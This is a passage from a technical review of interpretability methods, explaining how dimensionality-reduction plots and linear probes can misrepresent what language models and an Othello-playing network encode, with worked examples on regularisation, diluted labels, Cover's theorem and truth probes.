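Draganov and Dohn found similar problems when they ran UMAP on simple shapes. They started with points on a flat sheet in three dimensions and made two variants, one with a line of points at right angles to the sheet and the other with noise in the third dimension, including some extreme values. The PCA plots changed in both cases, but the UMAP plots stayed much the same. They then added 10 or 20 points to the surface of a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll, which left its shape unchanged. This time the PCA plots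 stayed the same and the UMAP plots varied considerably.

Draganov and Dohn also tested whether people can judge a network from such plots. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and used both t-SNE and UMAP to plot the activations of its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network was 72% accurate at one stage and over 90% accurate at the other three. Colleagues who tried to identify the least accurate stage from the plots succeeded about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing, so the plots may have helped a little. The test was informal, with no stated number of participants, and later layers also influence accuracy. Still, a gap of about 20 percentage points should have been easy to spot if the plots were a reliable way to examine what a network has learned, and Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that use them for this purpose.

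### Clustering is different from linear separability

Even a plot that showed the clusters perfectly would not establish whether a linear probe can separate the classes. For example, if two classes form parallel lines of points that are 20 units long and 2 units apart, a straight line between them separates them perfectly. But the average distance is 6.7 between two points on the same line and 7.2 between points on different lines, so by any measure based on average distances, the classes hardly form clusters. Wattenberg and colleagues found that t-SNE can draw two such lines almost correctly, but only within a certain range of perplexities.

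Classes can also form clusters without being linearly separable. In the earlier example, where each class sits at two opposite corners of a square, a plot may show four distinct clusters.

Some properties vary continuously and form no clusters. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) looked for clusters in the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. With the settings adjusted to leave as few points as possible unassigned, nearly all the points landed in one cluster. A UMAP plot showed a continuous path from noisy signals to clear ones. If such a path isn't too curved in the full space, a hyperplane across it could still separate the clear signals from the noisy ones.

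In *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025) confused clustering with separability. They studied how BERT, a 12-layer language model, represents phrasal verbs such as "give up" and prepositional verbs such as "look at". They trained two kinds of probe on the activation of the main verb and tested them on sentences with other verbs. Both reached 0.99 accuracy, one at layer 6 and the other at layer 8.

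Kissane and colleagues also computed the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). They rescaled every dimension to the same spread, subtracted the average distance between the classes from the average distance within them, and divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. A GDV of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The best layer reached only −0.049. They took this as a sign of weak linear separability and suggested that BERT may separate the two verb types non-linearly.

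That conclusion does not follow, because both probes, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, were linear. Their accuracy of 0.99 means that a flat boundary separates almost all the test sentences. The GDV measures how compact the classes are, and it can be close to zero even when the classes are perfectly separable. Suppose BERT's 768 dimensions were independent and one of them had one value for every phrasal verb and another for every prepositional verb. A linear probe could then be right every time, but the average distances within and between the classes would both be nearly 20 and would differ by only about 0.03, for a GDV of about −0.001. In the study too, the GDV was strongest at layers 3 and 4, even though the probes were less accurate there than at layers 6 to 8.

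### Plots and probe scores for hallucination

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) provides both plots and probe scores for the same models. The study gave true and false answers from four datasets to three 4-bit quantized language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, linear probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUC between 0.904 and 1.000. Small neural network probes raised the AUC by at most 0.01.

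Aiersilan plotted the activations of two models on one dataset of common misconceptions, at the layer where a probe did best, and describes the classes as clearly separated in both the PCA and t-SNE plots. But the best linear probe for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, still misclassified about one answer in six.

Another set of plots shows much worse separation. Aiersilan plotted the layer with the highest ratio of the distance between the class averages to the spread within the classes. In six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, that was layer 0, before the network had done any processing, and the two classes overlapped heavily. A layer-0 activation is the embedding of the answer's last token, so answers that end in the same token share the same point. The overlap is probably genuine, and it doesn't conflict with the high probe scores, which come from much deeper layers. A plot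 and a probe can be compared fairly only at the same layer. Choosing the layer by a ratio of distances also repeats the problem with the GDV, because the ratio can peak far from the layer where a linear probe works best.

### Checks that can expose artefacts

t-SNE and UMAP remain useful for exploring data, and some of their errors are easy to find. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points in 100 dimensions with a perplexity of 2, dramatic clusters appeared, but with a perplexity of 30 they were gone. Repeating a run with the same settings can also help. For a closed loop tied in a knot, five runs with a perplexity of 2 produced two circles and three different pictures with false breaks. With a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed.

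Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. It can rule out an accident of the starting positions, but an added constant doesn't affect t-SNE in any run, so exaggerated clusters will recur. Van der Maaten and Hinton consider it fairly harmless to pick the best of several plots, since the aim is only to see structure in the data at hand. Picking is riskier when the plot is presented as evidence that a network has learned a concept, because the researcher may favour the plot that shows the expected answer.

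*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) offers a more systematic check, which examines the links between neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP computes before drawing the plot. Precision is the share of a point's total link strength that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures how completely a point is connected to the rest of its class, directly or through a chain of points with the same label. If the links connect a class properly but the plot breaks it up, the drawing step introduced the error.

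They tried this on 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, divided into eight bundles. In one UMAP plot, one bundle appeared to cut another in two. The recall of the divided bundle was very high, so the cut was an artefact, and a second run with the same settings showed the bundle in one piece. Precision was lower for some of its points, which confirmed that the two bundles really were close to each other. For t-SNE on the same data, a search for the best balance of precision and recall found a perplexity of 606, far above the usual range.

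The same measures can show that the labels don't match the groups in the data. In recordings of six human activities, van der Hoorn and colleagues found that the links suggested only about three groups, because several activities shared many neighbours. No faithful drawing of those links would show six separate clusters. But a hyperplane may still separate the labels when precision is low. In the example with 100 coordinates, precision would be close to 0.5, about what random labels would give, and a linear probe could still be almost perfect.

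## How a linear probe can miss a linear signal

A linear probe works on the full activations, so it avoids the distortions of a plot. It can still score badly when a flat boundary would separate the classes well. Some methods of choosing the weights lead to a much worse boundary than others. The score also depends on the choice of layer, token and limit on the size of the weights, and researchers need enough examples to tell a weak signal from chance.

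### Two probes on the same points

Suppose activations have two coordinates. One class has its mean at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9, so an activation above its class mean in the first coordinate is usually above it in the second.

A difference-of-means probe subtracts one class mean from the other and gets the direction (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. Each mean lies one standard deviation from the boundary, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x.

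Fisher's linear discriminant also corrects for the covariance. Its direction W⁻¹d is proportional to (1, −0.9), so it scores each activation by the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second. The class means still score +1 and −1, but the variance of the scores falls:

1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19

The standard deviation is now 0.44, each mean lies 2.29 standard deviations from the boundary, and the accuracy is 99%. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it is useless on its own. But it contains most of the noise in the first coordinate, so the probe can subtract that noise.

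The separation s measures how far apart the classes are for the best linear probe. It is the gap between the class means along the best direction, in standard deviations:

s = √(dᵀW⁻¹d)

In this example s is 4.6, but the gap along the difference-of-means direction is 2. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2).

### The same gap in language models

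*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares how well linear probes distinguish factual text from hallucinated text in three datasets. The probes use the activations of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Linear probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
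| Fisher's discriminant, with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no limit on the weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, large weights penalised | 0.952 |

Someone who tried only the first probe would think the signal much weaker than it is. When Lee, Seo and Lim removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, detection fell to chance, and they conclude that a single shift between the means dominates the signal. The other directions can still be useful. In the two-coordinate example, removing the first coordinate also leaves a probe at chance, but adding the second coordinate to the first raises the accuracy from 84% to 99%.

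Difference of means is sometimes good enough. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models and six datasets. On a dataset about cities, difference of means was at least 97.9% accurate at the best layer of every model, about as good as anything else they tried. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims, it reached 83.4% in the largest model, while a carefully tuned logistic regression reached 90.9%. But when the team dropped a random fifth of the examples and recomputed the directions, the one from difference of means changed less on average than the one from logistic regression.

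Correcting for the covariance can introduce error, because the researcher has to estimate it. With 3,072 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 20,000 examples, the estimated variances would range from 0.37 to 1.94 even if the true variance were 1 in every direction. Inverting the matrix then gives too much weight to the directions whose variance was underestimated. With 1.22 million examples, the range narrows to between 0.90 and 1.10. Using all the data instead of 20,000 examples raised the AUC of Fisher's discriminant from 0.557 to 0.610 on one model and from 0.599 to 0.632 on another.

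Shrinkage helps with small samples by pulling the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix, such as one with no correlations. Once Bhandari's team used all their data, shrinkage made hardly any difference to their results.

### Too little or too much regularisation

Logistic regression doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, but it has a different problem when a hyperplane separates the training data perfectly. Doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves the boundary where it is and makes the probe more confident. Since every training answer is already right, more confidence always reduces the training loss, and the weights can grow without limit. Researchers therefore usually add a term that punishes large weights:

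average loss + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

If the researcher sets λ too small, the probe can use tiny accidental differences between the training examples. A very large λ causes a less obvious error. It keeps the weights close to zero, where the loss falls fastest in the direction of the difference between the class means, so logistic regression turns into a difference-of-means probe. In the two-coordinate example, its accuracy would drop from 99% towards 84%.

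To measure the effect of tuning λ, Gao and colleagues compared a fixed value, equivalent to the default in the widely used software library scikit-learn, with the best of 100 values on a separate validation set. Tuning raised the accuracy at the best layer from 83.6% to 86.6%, averaged over all models and datasets. On a hate speech dataset, it raised accuracy for the largest model from 72.6% to 79.0%. The default penalty was also too weak for the hallucination data, where Lee, Seo and Lim used one a thousand times stronger.

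### The wrong layer or token

In Lee, Seo and Lim's three models, the best layers for detecting hallucinations were the 14th, 16th and 18th. Being a few layers off made little difference, as always using the middle layer gave an average AUC of 0.941, against 0.952 for the best layer. The choice of layer can matter much more. For CounterFact in Gao's largest model, the difference-of-means probe averaged 71.2% over all layers and 83.4% at the best one. A researcher who tries every layer should choose between them on validation data, as Gao's team did, because the highest of 80 test scores will be partly due to luck.

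The choice of token can matter even more. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's answers to trivia questions and trained probes on the activations at that word to tell whether it was right. They then applied the same probes to the last token of the answer, without the added word. In Gemma-2-2b-it the logistic regression probe still had an AUC of 0.64, but the difference-of-means probe was no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-3B no probe, linear or nonlinear, beat chance. Small neural networks trained directly on the last token reached AUCs of 0.62 to 0.77 in the three models studied, so that token did carry information about correctness, but the probes trained at the added word used the wrong direction to read it.

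Averaging over tokens avoids having to choose one, but it can weaken the signal. Suppose only one of 16 tokens carries the concept, the gap between the means at that token is s = 4 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise in different tokens is independent. Averaging divides the gap by 16 and the standard deviation by 4, so s falls to 1 and the best AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.76. If the tokens share their noise, as they might when it comes from the topic of the text, averaging doesn't reduce the noise, so s falls to 0.25 and the best AUC to 0.57.

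### Cover's theorem and separable training data

A probe can also look better than it is, and this determines which scores can count as failures. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. For n points in d dimensions, the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1, and is zero if i is larger than n − 1. The points have to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. With 20 points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 19 + 171) = 382, the figure quoted earlier for a plot.

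*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the result by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the existing points that a hyperplane can separate yields either one or two such labellings when a new point is added. It yields two if one of the separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, because shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that yield two is the count for the same existing points in a space with one dimension fewer. Repeating this step produces the sum.

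When n is at most d + 1, the sum is 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings. When n is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half that number. In a large space, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate drops abruptly around n = 2(d + 1). With 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate all labellings of 4,097 points, 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points and about 1% of those of 8,400.

Orhan's argument also explains why success on the training data is such weak evidence of success on new data. If there are no more training points than dimensions, then for every labelling of those points, hyperplanes that fit the labels equally well can classify any new point as either positive or negative.

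37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects that theories of this kind treat all labellings as equally likely, which real labels are not. The objection matters only for larger samples, where real labels are probably easier to separate than random ones. With fewer points than dimensions, every labelling is separable if the points are in general position. Two identical activations with different labels would break that condition.

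Gao and colleagues tested whether real activations were linearly separable for six datasets at 28 layers, or 168 combinations. A linear classifier reached zero training errors in 152 of them. The true number may be higher, because training did not always converge and could have missed a boundary that exists. The hate speech training data were separable at 26 of the 28 layers, but on held-out examples even the tuned probes were only 74% to 79% accurate at the best layer of each of the six models.

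When there are fewer examples than dimensions, an imperfect training score usually comes from a strong regularization penalty, unfinished training or duplicate inputs with conflicting labels. Only failure on held-out data can be evidence that the signal is weak or missing.

### Labels that most inputs cannot support

A probe's failure on held-out data is still ambiguous if many of the inputs contain no trace of the concept. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model encodes gender. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe gets an AUC of 1.0. On realistic texts, where 70% of the sentences don't mention gender, the same probe on the same model gets 0.70. With only a hundred sentences and fewer mentions of gender, it gets 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

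In Hai and Li's model, every input has a positive or negative label, but only a fraction α of the inputs carry the signal. The activations of these marked inputs form two normally distributed clusters with separation s. The activations of the other, neutral inputs form a third cluster midway between the first two, regardless of label.

Since AUC compares a random positive example with a random negative one, there are three cases to add up. Both examples are marked with probability α², and the positive one then wins with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α). The gap between them is then half as large, and the positive one wins with probability Φ(s/(2√2)). If neither is marked, the result is a coin toss. The best possible AUC is therefore

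α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Take s = 8 and α = 0.3. The clusters are so far apart that Φ(s/√2) is 1 to six decimal places, and Φ(s/(2√2)) is 0.998:

0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754

The model here separates the marked inputs almost perfectly, and the AUC is about 0.75 only because of the neutral ones. An AUC that low would normally suggest that the model encodes the concept weakly. Increasing s barely helps, because the AUC at α = 0.3 can't exceed 0.755 at any value of s. When every input is marked, any s above 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997, so we can't use AUC to tell a clear signal from a much stronger one.

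Hai and Li prove that the same limit applies to non-linear probes. In their model, the odds that an input is positive always rise with the best linear score, so no other function of the activation can rank the inputs better.

### How much data a null result needs

Even when the best possible AUC is above 0.5, the difference may not be detectable on a small test set. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUC on n held-out examples, half of them positive, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 examples.

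Suppose the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. The best possible AUC must then exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 standard deviations (1.645 for the false-alarm risk plus 0.842 for the chance of detection). Combining this condition with the formula for the AUC gives the smallest fraction of marked inputs that a test can reliably detect.

| Held-out examples | Weak signal (s = 1) | Strong signal (s = 8) |
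|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 16% |
| 300 | 31% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 5% |

For weak signals, Hai and Li give a shortcut in which z₁ + z₂ stands for the 2.49:

smallest α ≈ 2.05·(z₁ + z₂) / (s·√n)

Halving the detectable fraction therefore takes four times as many examples. The shortcut gives too low a fraction for strong signals. At s = 8 and n = 300, it gives 4% instead of 9%, because the threshold hardly depends on s above a separation of about 6.

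These limits apply to a probe that already uses the best direction. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed a marked fraction about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Hai and Li also found that cross-validation, which puts each example in the test set in turn, made chance scores vary 17% to 31% more than the formula predicts. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as five independent experiments raised the false alarm rate from 5% to between 22% and 37%.

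Hai and Li recommend that auditors report a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". To claim that a signal is absent, a researcher would need something like an equivalence test, which checks whether the score is reliably below a stated limit.

### The curvature ceiling

The activations might also lie on a curved surface. The shortest route along the ground between two opposite points on the Earth is about 20,000 km, but a straight tunnel would be only about 12,700 km long. A linear probe measures along the tunnel. For two classes on a sphere with curvature κ, and therefore a radius of 1/√κ, Hai and Li give the straight-line distance as

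(2/√κ)·sin(√κ·r/2)

where r is the distance along the surface. It can't exceed the diameter, 2/√κ, however long the route along the surface is. If the noise along that line has a standard deviation of σ, the AUC of a linear probe is at most about Φ(√2/(√κ·σ)). A sphere of radius 1 with σ = 1 has a ceiling of 0.92, but with σ = 0.25 the ceiling is practically 1. Curvature therefore hurts a linear probe only if the sphere is small compared with the noise.

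In simulations with noise in every direction, a probe that measured distances along the surface did about as well as a linear probe, though in principle it could do better. Hai and Li gave one classifier the exact shape of the sphere, and in one typical case its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise had blurred each point's position on the surface. They did not measure the noise in language models in a way that would let them calculate the ceiling on performance there, so this ceiling remains a possible but undemonstrated explanation for a failed probe.

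### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the formula for diluted labels on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 340 pairs of sentences for gender, race, religion and age, where the two sentences in each pair differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They added 680 neutral sentences that used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts, and labelled these at random.

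When all the sentences were marked, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the estimated separation ranged from 8 to 40. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the formula's maximum of about 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the small training sample. When they varied the marked fraction, the formula's predictions were typically off by 0.015.

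This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because s was at least 8 everywhere. The predictions therefore depended almost entirely on α, which Hai and Li set by giving the neutral sentences random labels. More natural paraphrases gave a better test of the role of s because they roughly halved the separation, which fell to 2.8 for gender in Qwen. At that separation, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.977 when all sentences are marked, and the probe scored 0.984.

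Dilution also made the choice of layer matter. With only marked sentences, nearly every layer of BERT and the smallest GPT-2 gave a perfect score. With 30% marked, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher. The best layer was often the first or second, probably because the signal is a single word and these layers are close to the input.

### Non-linear probes on small samples

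When a linear probe fails, researchers often try a non-linear one. Hai and Li trained two kinds on the same data, a kernel method and a small neural network (MLP), at marked fractions of 10%, 30% and 100%. With 300 samples, both usually did worse than the linear probe, with a median difference in AUC over 72 settings of −0.068 for the kernel method and −0.015 for the MLP. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, the MLP in 53 and the kernel method in 46. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and by at most 0.035. Three of the four were in BERT, where the linear probes were furthest below the theoretical limit.

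The result may not hold for larger samples. Bhandari and colleagues had between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples for each model, and their MLPs beat every linear probe on new questions from the same dataset. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUC was 0.73 for the MLP and 0.63 for the best linear probe. But their task favoured non-linear probes, because whether "True" is the right word depends on both the word and the answer. They acknowledge that the MLP may be combining the two itself. With only a few hundred samples, a failed non-linear probe adds little to the evidence from a linear one, because the non-linear probe has more to learn from the same data.

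### What the formulas assume

The AUC formula requires all three clusters to be normally distributed with the same covariance, and each input to be either fully marked or fully neutral. The limit on non-linear probes also requires the neutral cluster to lie midway between the other two. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the neutral cluster lay between the two classes, though not always close to the middle. In the other two combinations, it lay slightly beyond one of the classes, but the predictions were no worse. The detection threshold applies to independent held-out examples scored by a fixed probe, and the curvature ceiling applies to classes that each occupy a small patch of a perfect sphere.

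The most doubtful assumption for ordinary text is that neutral inputs carry no information about their labels. Hai and Li labelled 160 of their neutral sentences about professions by whether men or women dominate the profession. Probes trained only to distinguish words such as "man" and "woman" separated the two groups with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.87. The random labels kept this information out of the main experiments, but labels in real data may well follow stereotypes. When Hai and Li made the labels match the stereotype three times out of four, the AUC at low marked fractions levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. An auditor who counted only explicit mentions of gender would underestimate how much signal such data contain.

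## How labels and datasets can make a probe fail

A linear probe can have plenty of examples, the right layer and well-tuned settings, and still fail because its labels don't match any distinction that the network encodes as a direction. The inputs may also vary so much in other ways that the concept is hard to find. The best-known case of mismatched labels involves a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two teams probed it for the same board positions and drew opposite conclusions about how it encodes them.

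### A network that predicts Othello moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with black moving first. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

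Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the names of the squares in order of play, such as D3 or E6, and was never given the rules or the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network retrained without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made only 0.02% errors.

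Li and colleagues suspected that the network kept track of the board. They trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and found these error rates across the eight layers:

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% to 23.1% | 26.7% to 28.9% |
| Small neural network (MLP) | 1.7% to 11.3% | 25.4% to 26.4% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error of 47%. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the MLP was almost perfect at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

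### Mine, yours and empty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted this and examined individual neurons. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc of the player about to move.

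This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal. The network therefore needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move, but not whether that player is black or white.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as mine, yours and empty. A linear probe was then 99.6% accurate at the best layer on 1,000 held-out games. With the colour labels, a linear probe reached only 75.0% and an MLP 98.7%. The network and the type of linear probe were the same, so the difference came from the labels. Hazineh and Zhang later found linear board information even in a single-layer Othello model.

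### Why colour becomes an exclusive-or

Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The colour of the disc is then the product t·r, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = +1) | Mine (r = +1) | Black |
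| Black (t = +1) | Yours (r = −1) | White |
| White (t = −1) | Mine (r = +1) | White |
| White (t = −1) | Yours (r = −1) | Black |

If we plot t against r, the black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two. This pattern is an exclusive-or (XOR), because a disc is white when either white is to move or the disc is "yours", but not both.

To see why no line separates the colours, suppose that a probe could read both numbers perfectly and computed the score a·r + c·t + b. Black discs need a positive score in both of their rows:

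a + c + b > 0 and −a − c + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0. White discs need a negative score in both of theirs:

a − c + b < 0 and −a + c + b < 0

Adding these gives 2b < 0. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so no weights work, however much data the researcher collects.

A difference-of-means probe fails for a related reason. If u is the direction in which the network encodes r, the mean activation for black discs minus the mean for white discs is 2u on black's turns and −2u on white's turns. When a researcher pools the turns, these differences cancel. Nanda had trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves before trying the new labels. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites.

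The derivation also explains why the linear probe's error was close to 20% instead of 47%. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can detect empty squares under either set of labels. If it got every empty square right and guessed the colour of the other 47%, it would be wrong 23.5% of the time. Li's team measured errors only slightly lower than that.

Even that small advantage probably doesn't come from tracking the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a linear classifier on simple facts about the moves that ignored captures, such as which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. It predicted the colour labels with 76.8% accuracy, and adding the network's activations lowered this by 0.1 percentage points. For the relative labels (mine, yours and empty), the same facts gave 80.8% accuracy, and adding the activations raised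 it to 98.9%. A linear probe can therefore read the effect of captures from the activations, but only with the relative labels.

The MLP succeeded with the colour labels because it can compute a product. Nanda guesses that it read two linear features, whose turn it was and who owned the disc, and combined them itself.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both teams also tested whether the network uses the information their probes found. In each of 1,000 positions, they edited the activations so that one disc appeared to change colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

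Li's team edited the activations step by step until the MLP probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this in each of the last five layers. Nanda's team simply added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer.

| Method | Average errors per position |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.72 |
| Editing with the MLP probe | 0.12 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 |

The figure without intervention comes from Nanda's team; Li's team measured 2.68. Li's team also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda's team also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

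Li's team was therefore right that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but wrong to infer that it was nonlinear from the failure of linear probes on one set of labels. Their successful edits could not have exposed this mistake, because an MLP can guide an edit equally well whether it combines two linear features or reads a curved representation.

The network also doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained relative probes with 99.4% accuracy, removed their directions from the activations and trained new probes. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three labels at random.

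### A re-examination without probes

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared them in pairs without any board labels, by looking for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. After alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair, the games and the method.

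They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the two earlier studies. The comparison covers more kinds of model, and because it uses no labels, nobody could have produced the similarity by choosing convenient ones. But without labels, it also can't show whether the models encode colour or ownership, and the models may share something other than the board, such as the list of moves so far. The comparison also used versions trained on only 20,000 games, whose top predictions on the random games were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so they can hardly have had an accurate board.

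### True and false statements

The Othello researchers could calculate every label from the game's rules. Labels such as "true" and "false" are harder to match to whatever a language model encodes, because many other properties of a sentence are related to its truth.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to remove these complications by writing datasets in which little except truth varies. Each dataset uses a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and covers facts that the models have very probably learned. When they plotted activations from the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the true and false statements separated in the first two principal components. PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, and in these datasets those directions often corresponded to truth.

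Small changes could stop the plots from separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark took the activation at the full stop after each statement. When they used the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, so those ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, statements about the sizes of numbers clustered by features such as the word "eighty".

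More varied statements are even harder to separate. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found that true and false statements about cities separated clearly in PCA plots of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations, while two collections of more varied claims, CommonClaim and CounterFact, formed a single cloud. They describe this as a sign of limited linear separability, but a PCA plot can't show that. Their own probes, trained on the simple statements, could still partly tell true claims from false ones in both collections.

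The labels are also less reliable for such claims. When Long and colleagues asked the model directly, it judged 97% of the simple positive statements correctly, but only about 75% of those in CounterFact and 76% in CommonClaim. If the activations encoded exactly what the model judges to be true, a perfect probe for that would still disagree with the labels on about a quarter of the statements in these two datasets. A researcher might blame the probe or the model for this disagreement, even though it arises because the labels record whether a statement is true and the probe detects whether the model judges it true.

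### When the direction reverses between datasets

A probe can separate true from false statements perfectly in one dataset and get nearly everything wrong in another. The table gives the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. The "Wording only" column comes from Garg, who trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model.

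| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

At 7% accuracy, the probe separated the statements well but had the answers the wrong way round, so the signal was not missing. This is probably because it had learned whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. If a network encoded only this comparison and which of the two phrases the statement used, truth would be an exclusive-or of those two features, and a linear probe on the pooled statements would fail as it did with the colours in Othello.

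Pooling helped in this case, because the probes trained on both kinds of comparison were 97% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. These models must therefore also have a direction that works for all three kinds of statement. Mixing datasets in which a misleading feature points in opposite directions makes that feature useless to the probe. The probe can then succeed only if the network has another direction that fits all the data. Othello-GPT has no such direction for colour, so the probe fails there.

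Marks and Tegmark explain the negated statements in a similar way. A model might encode how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. A close association goes with truth in statements like "The city of Beijing is in China", but with falsehood when "not" is added. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite for the plain and negated versions. The two directions were at right angles a little later and aligned in later layers. Whether a dataset that pools both versions is separable can therefore depend on the layer.

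The "wording only" column also shows when a probe's success means little. Garg's classifier reached 99% on new "larger than" statements, presumably because statements that begin with "ninety" are usually true. A probe that does equally well on the same dataset gives no evidence that the model represents truth. Wording barely helped on most of the other datasets, and it did no better than chance on the transfers to Spanish translations.

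### How much of the variance is truth?

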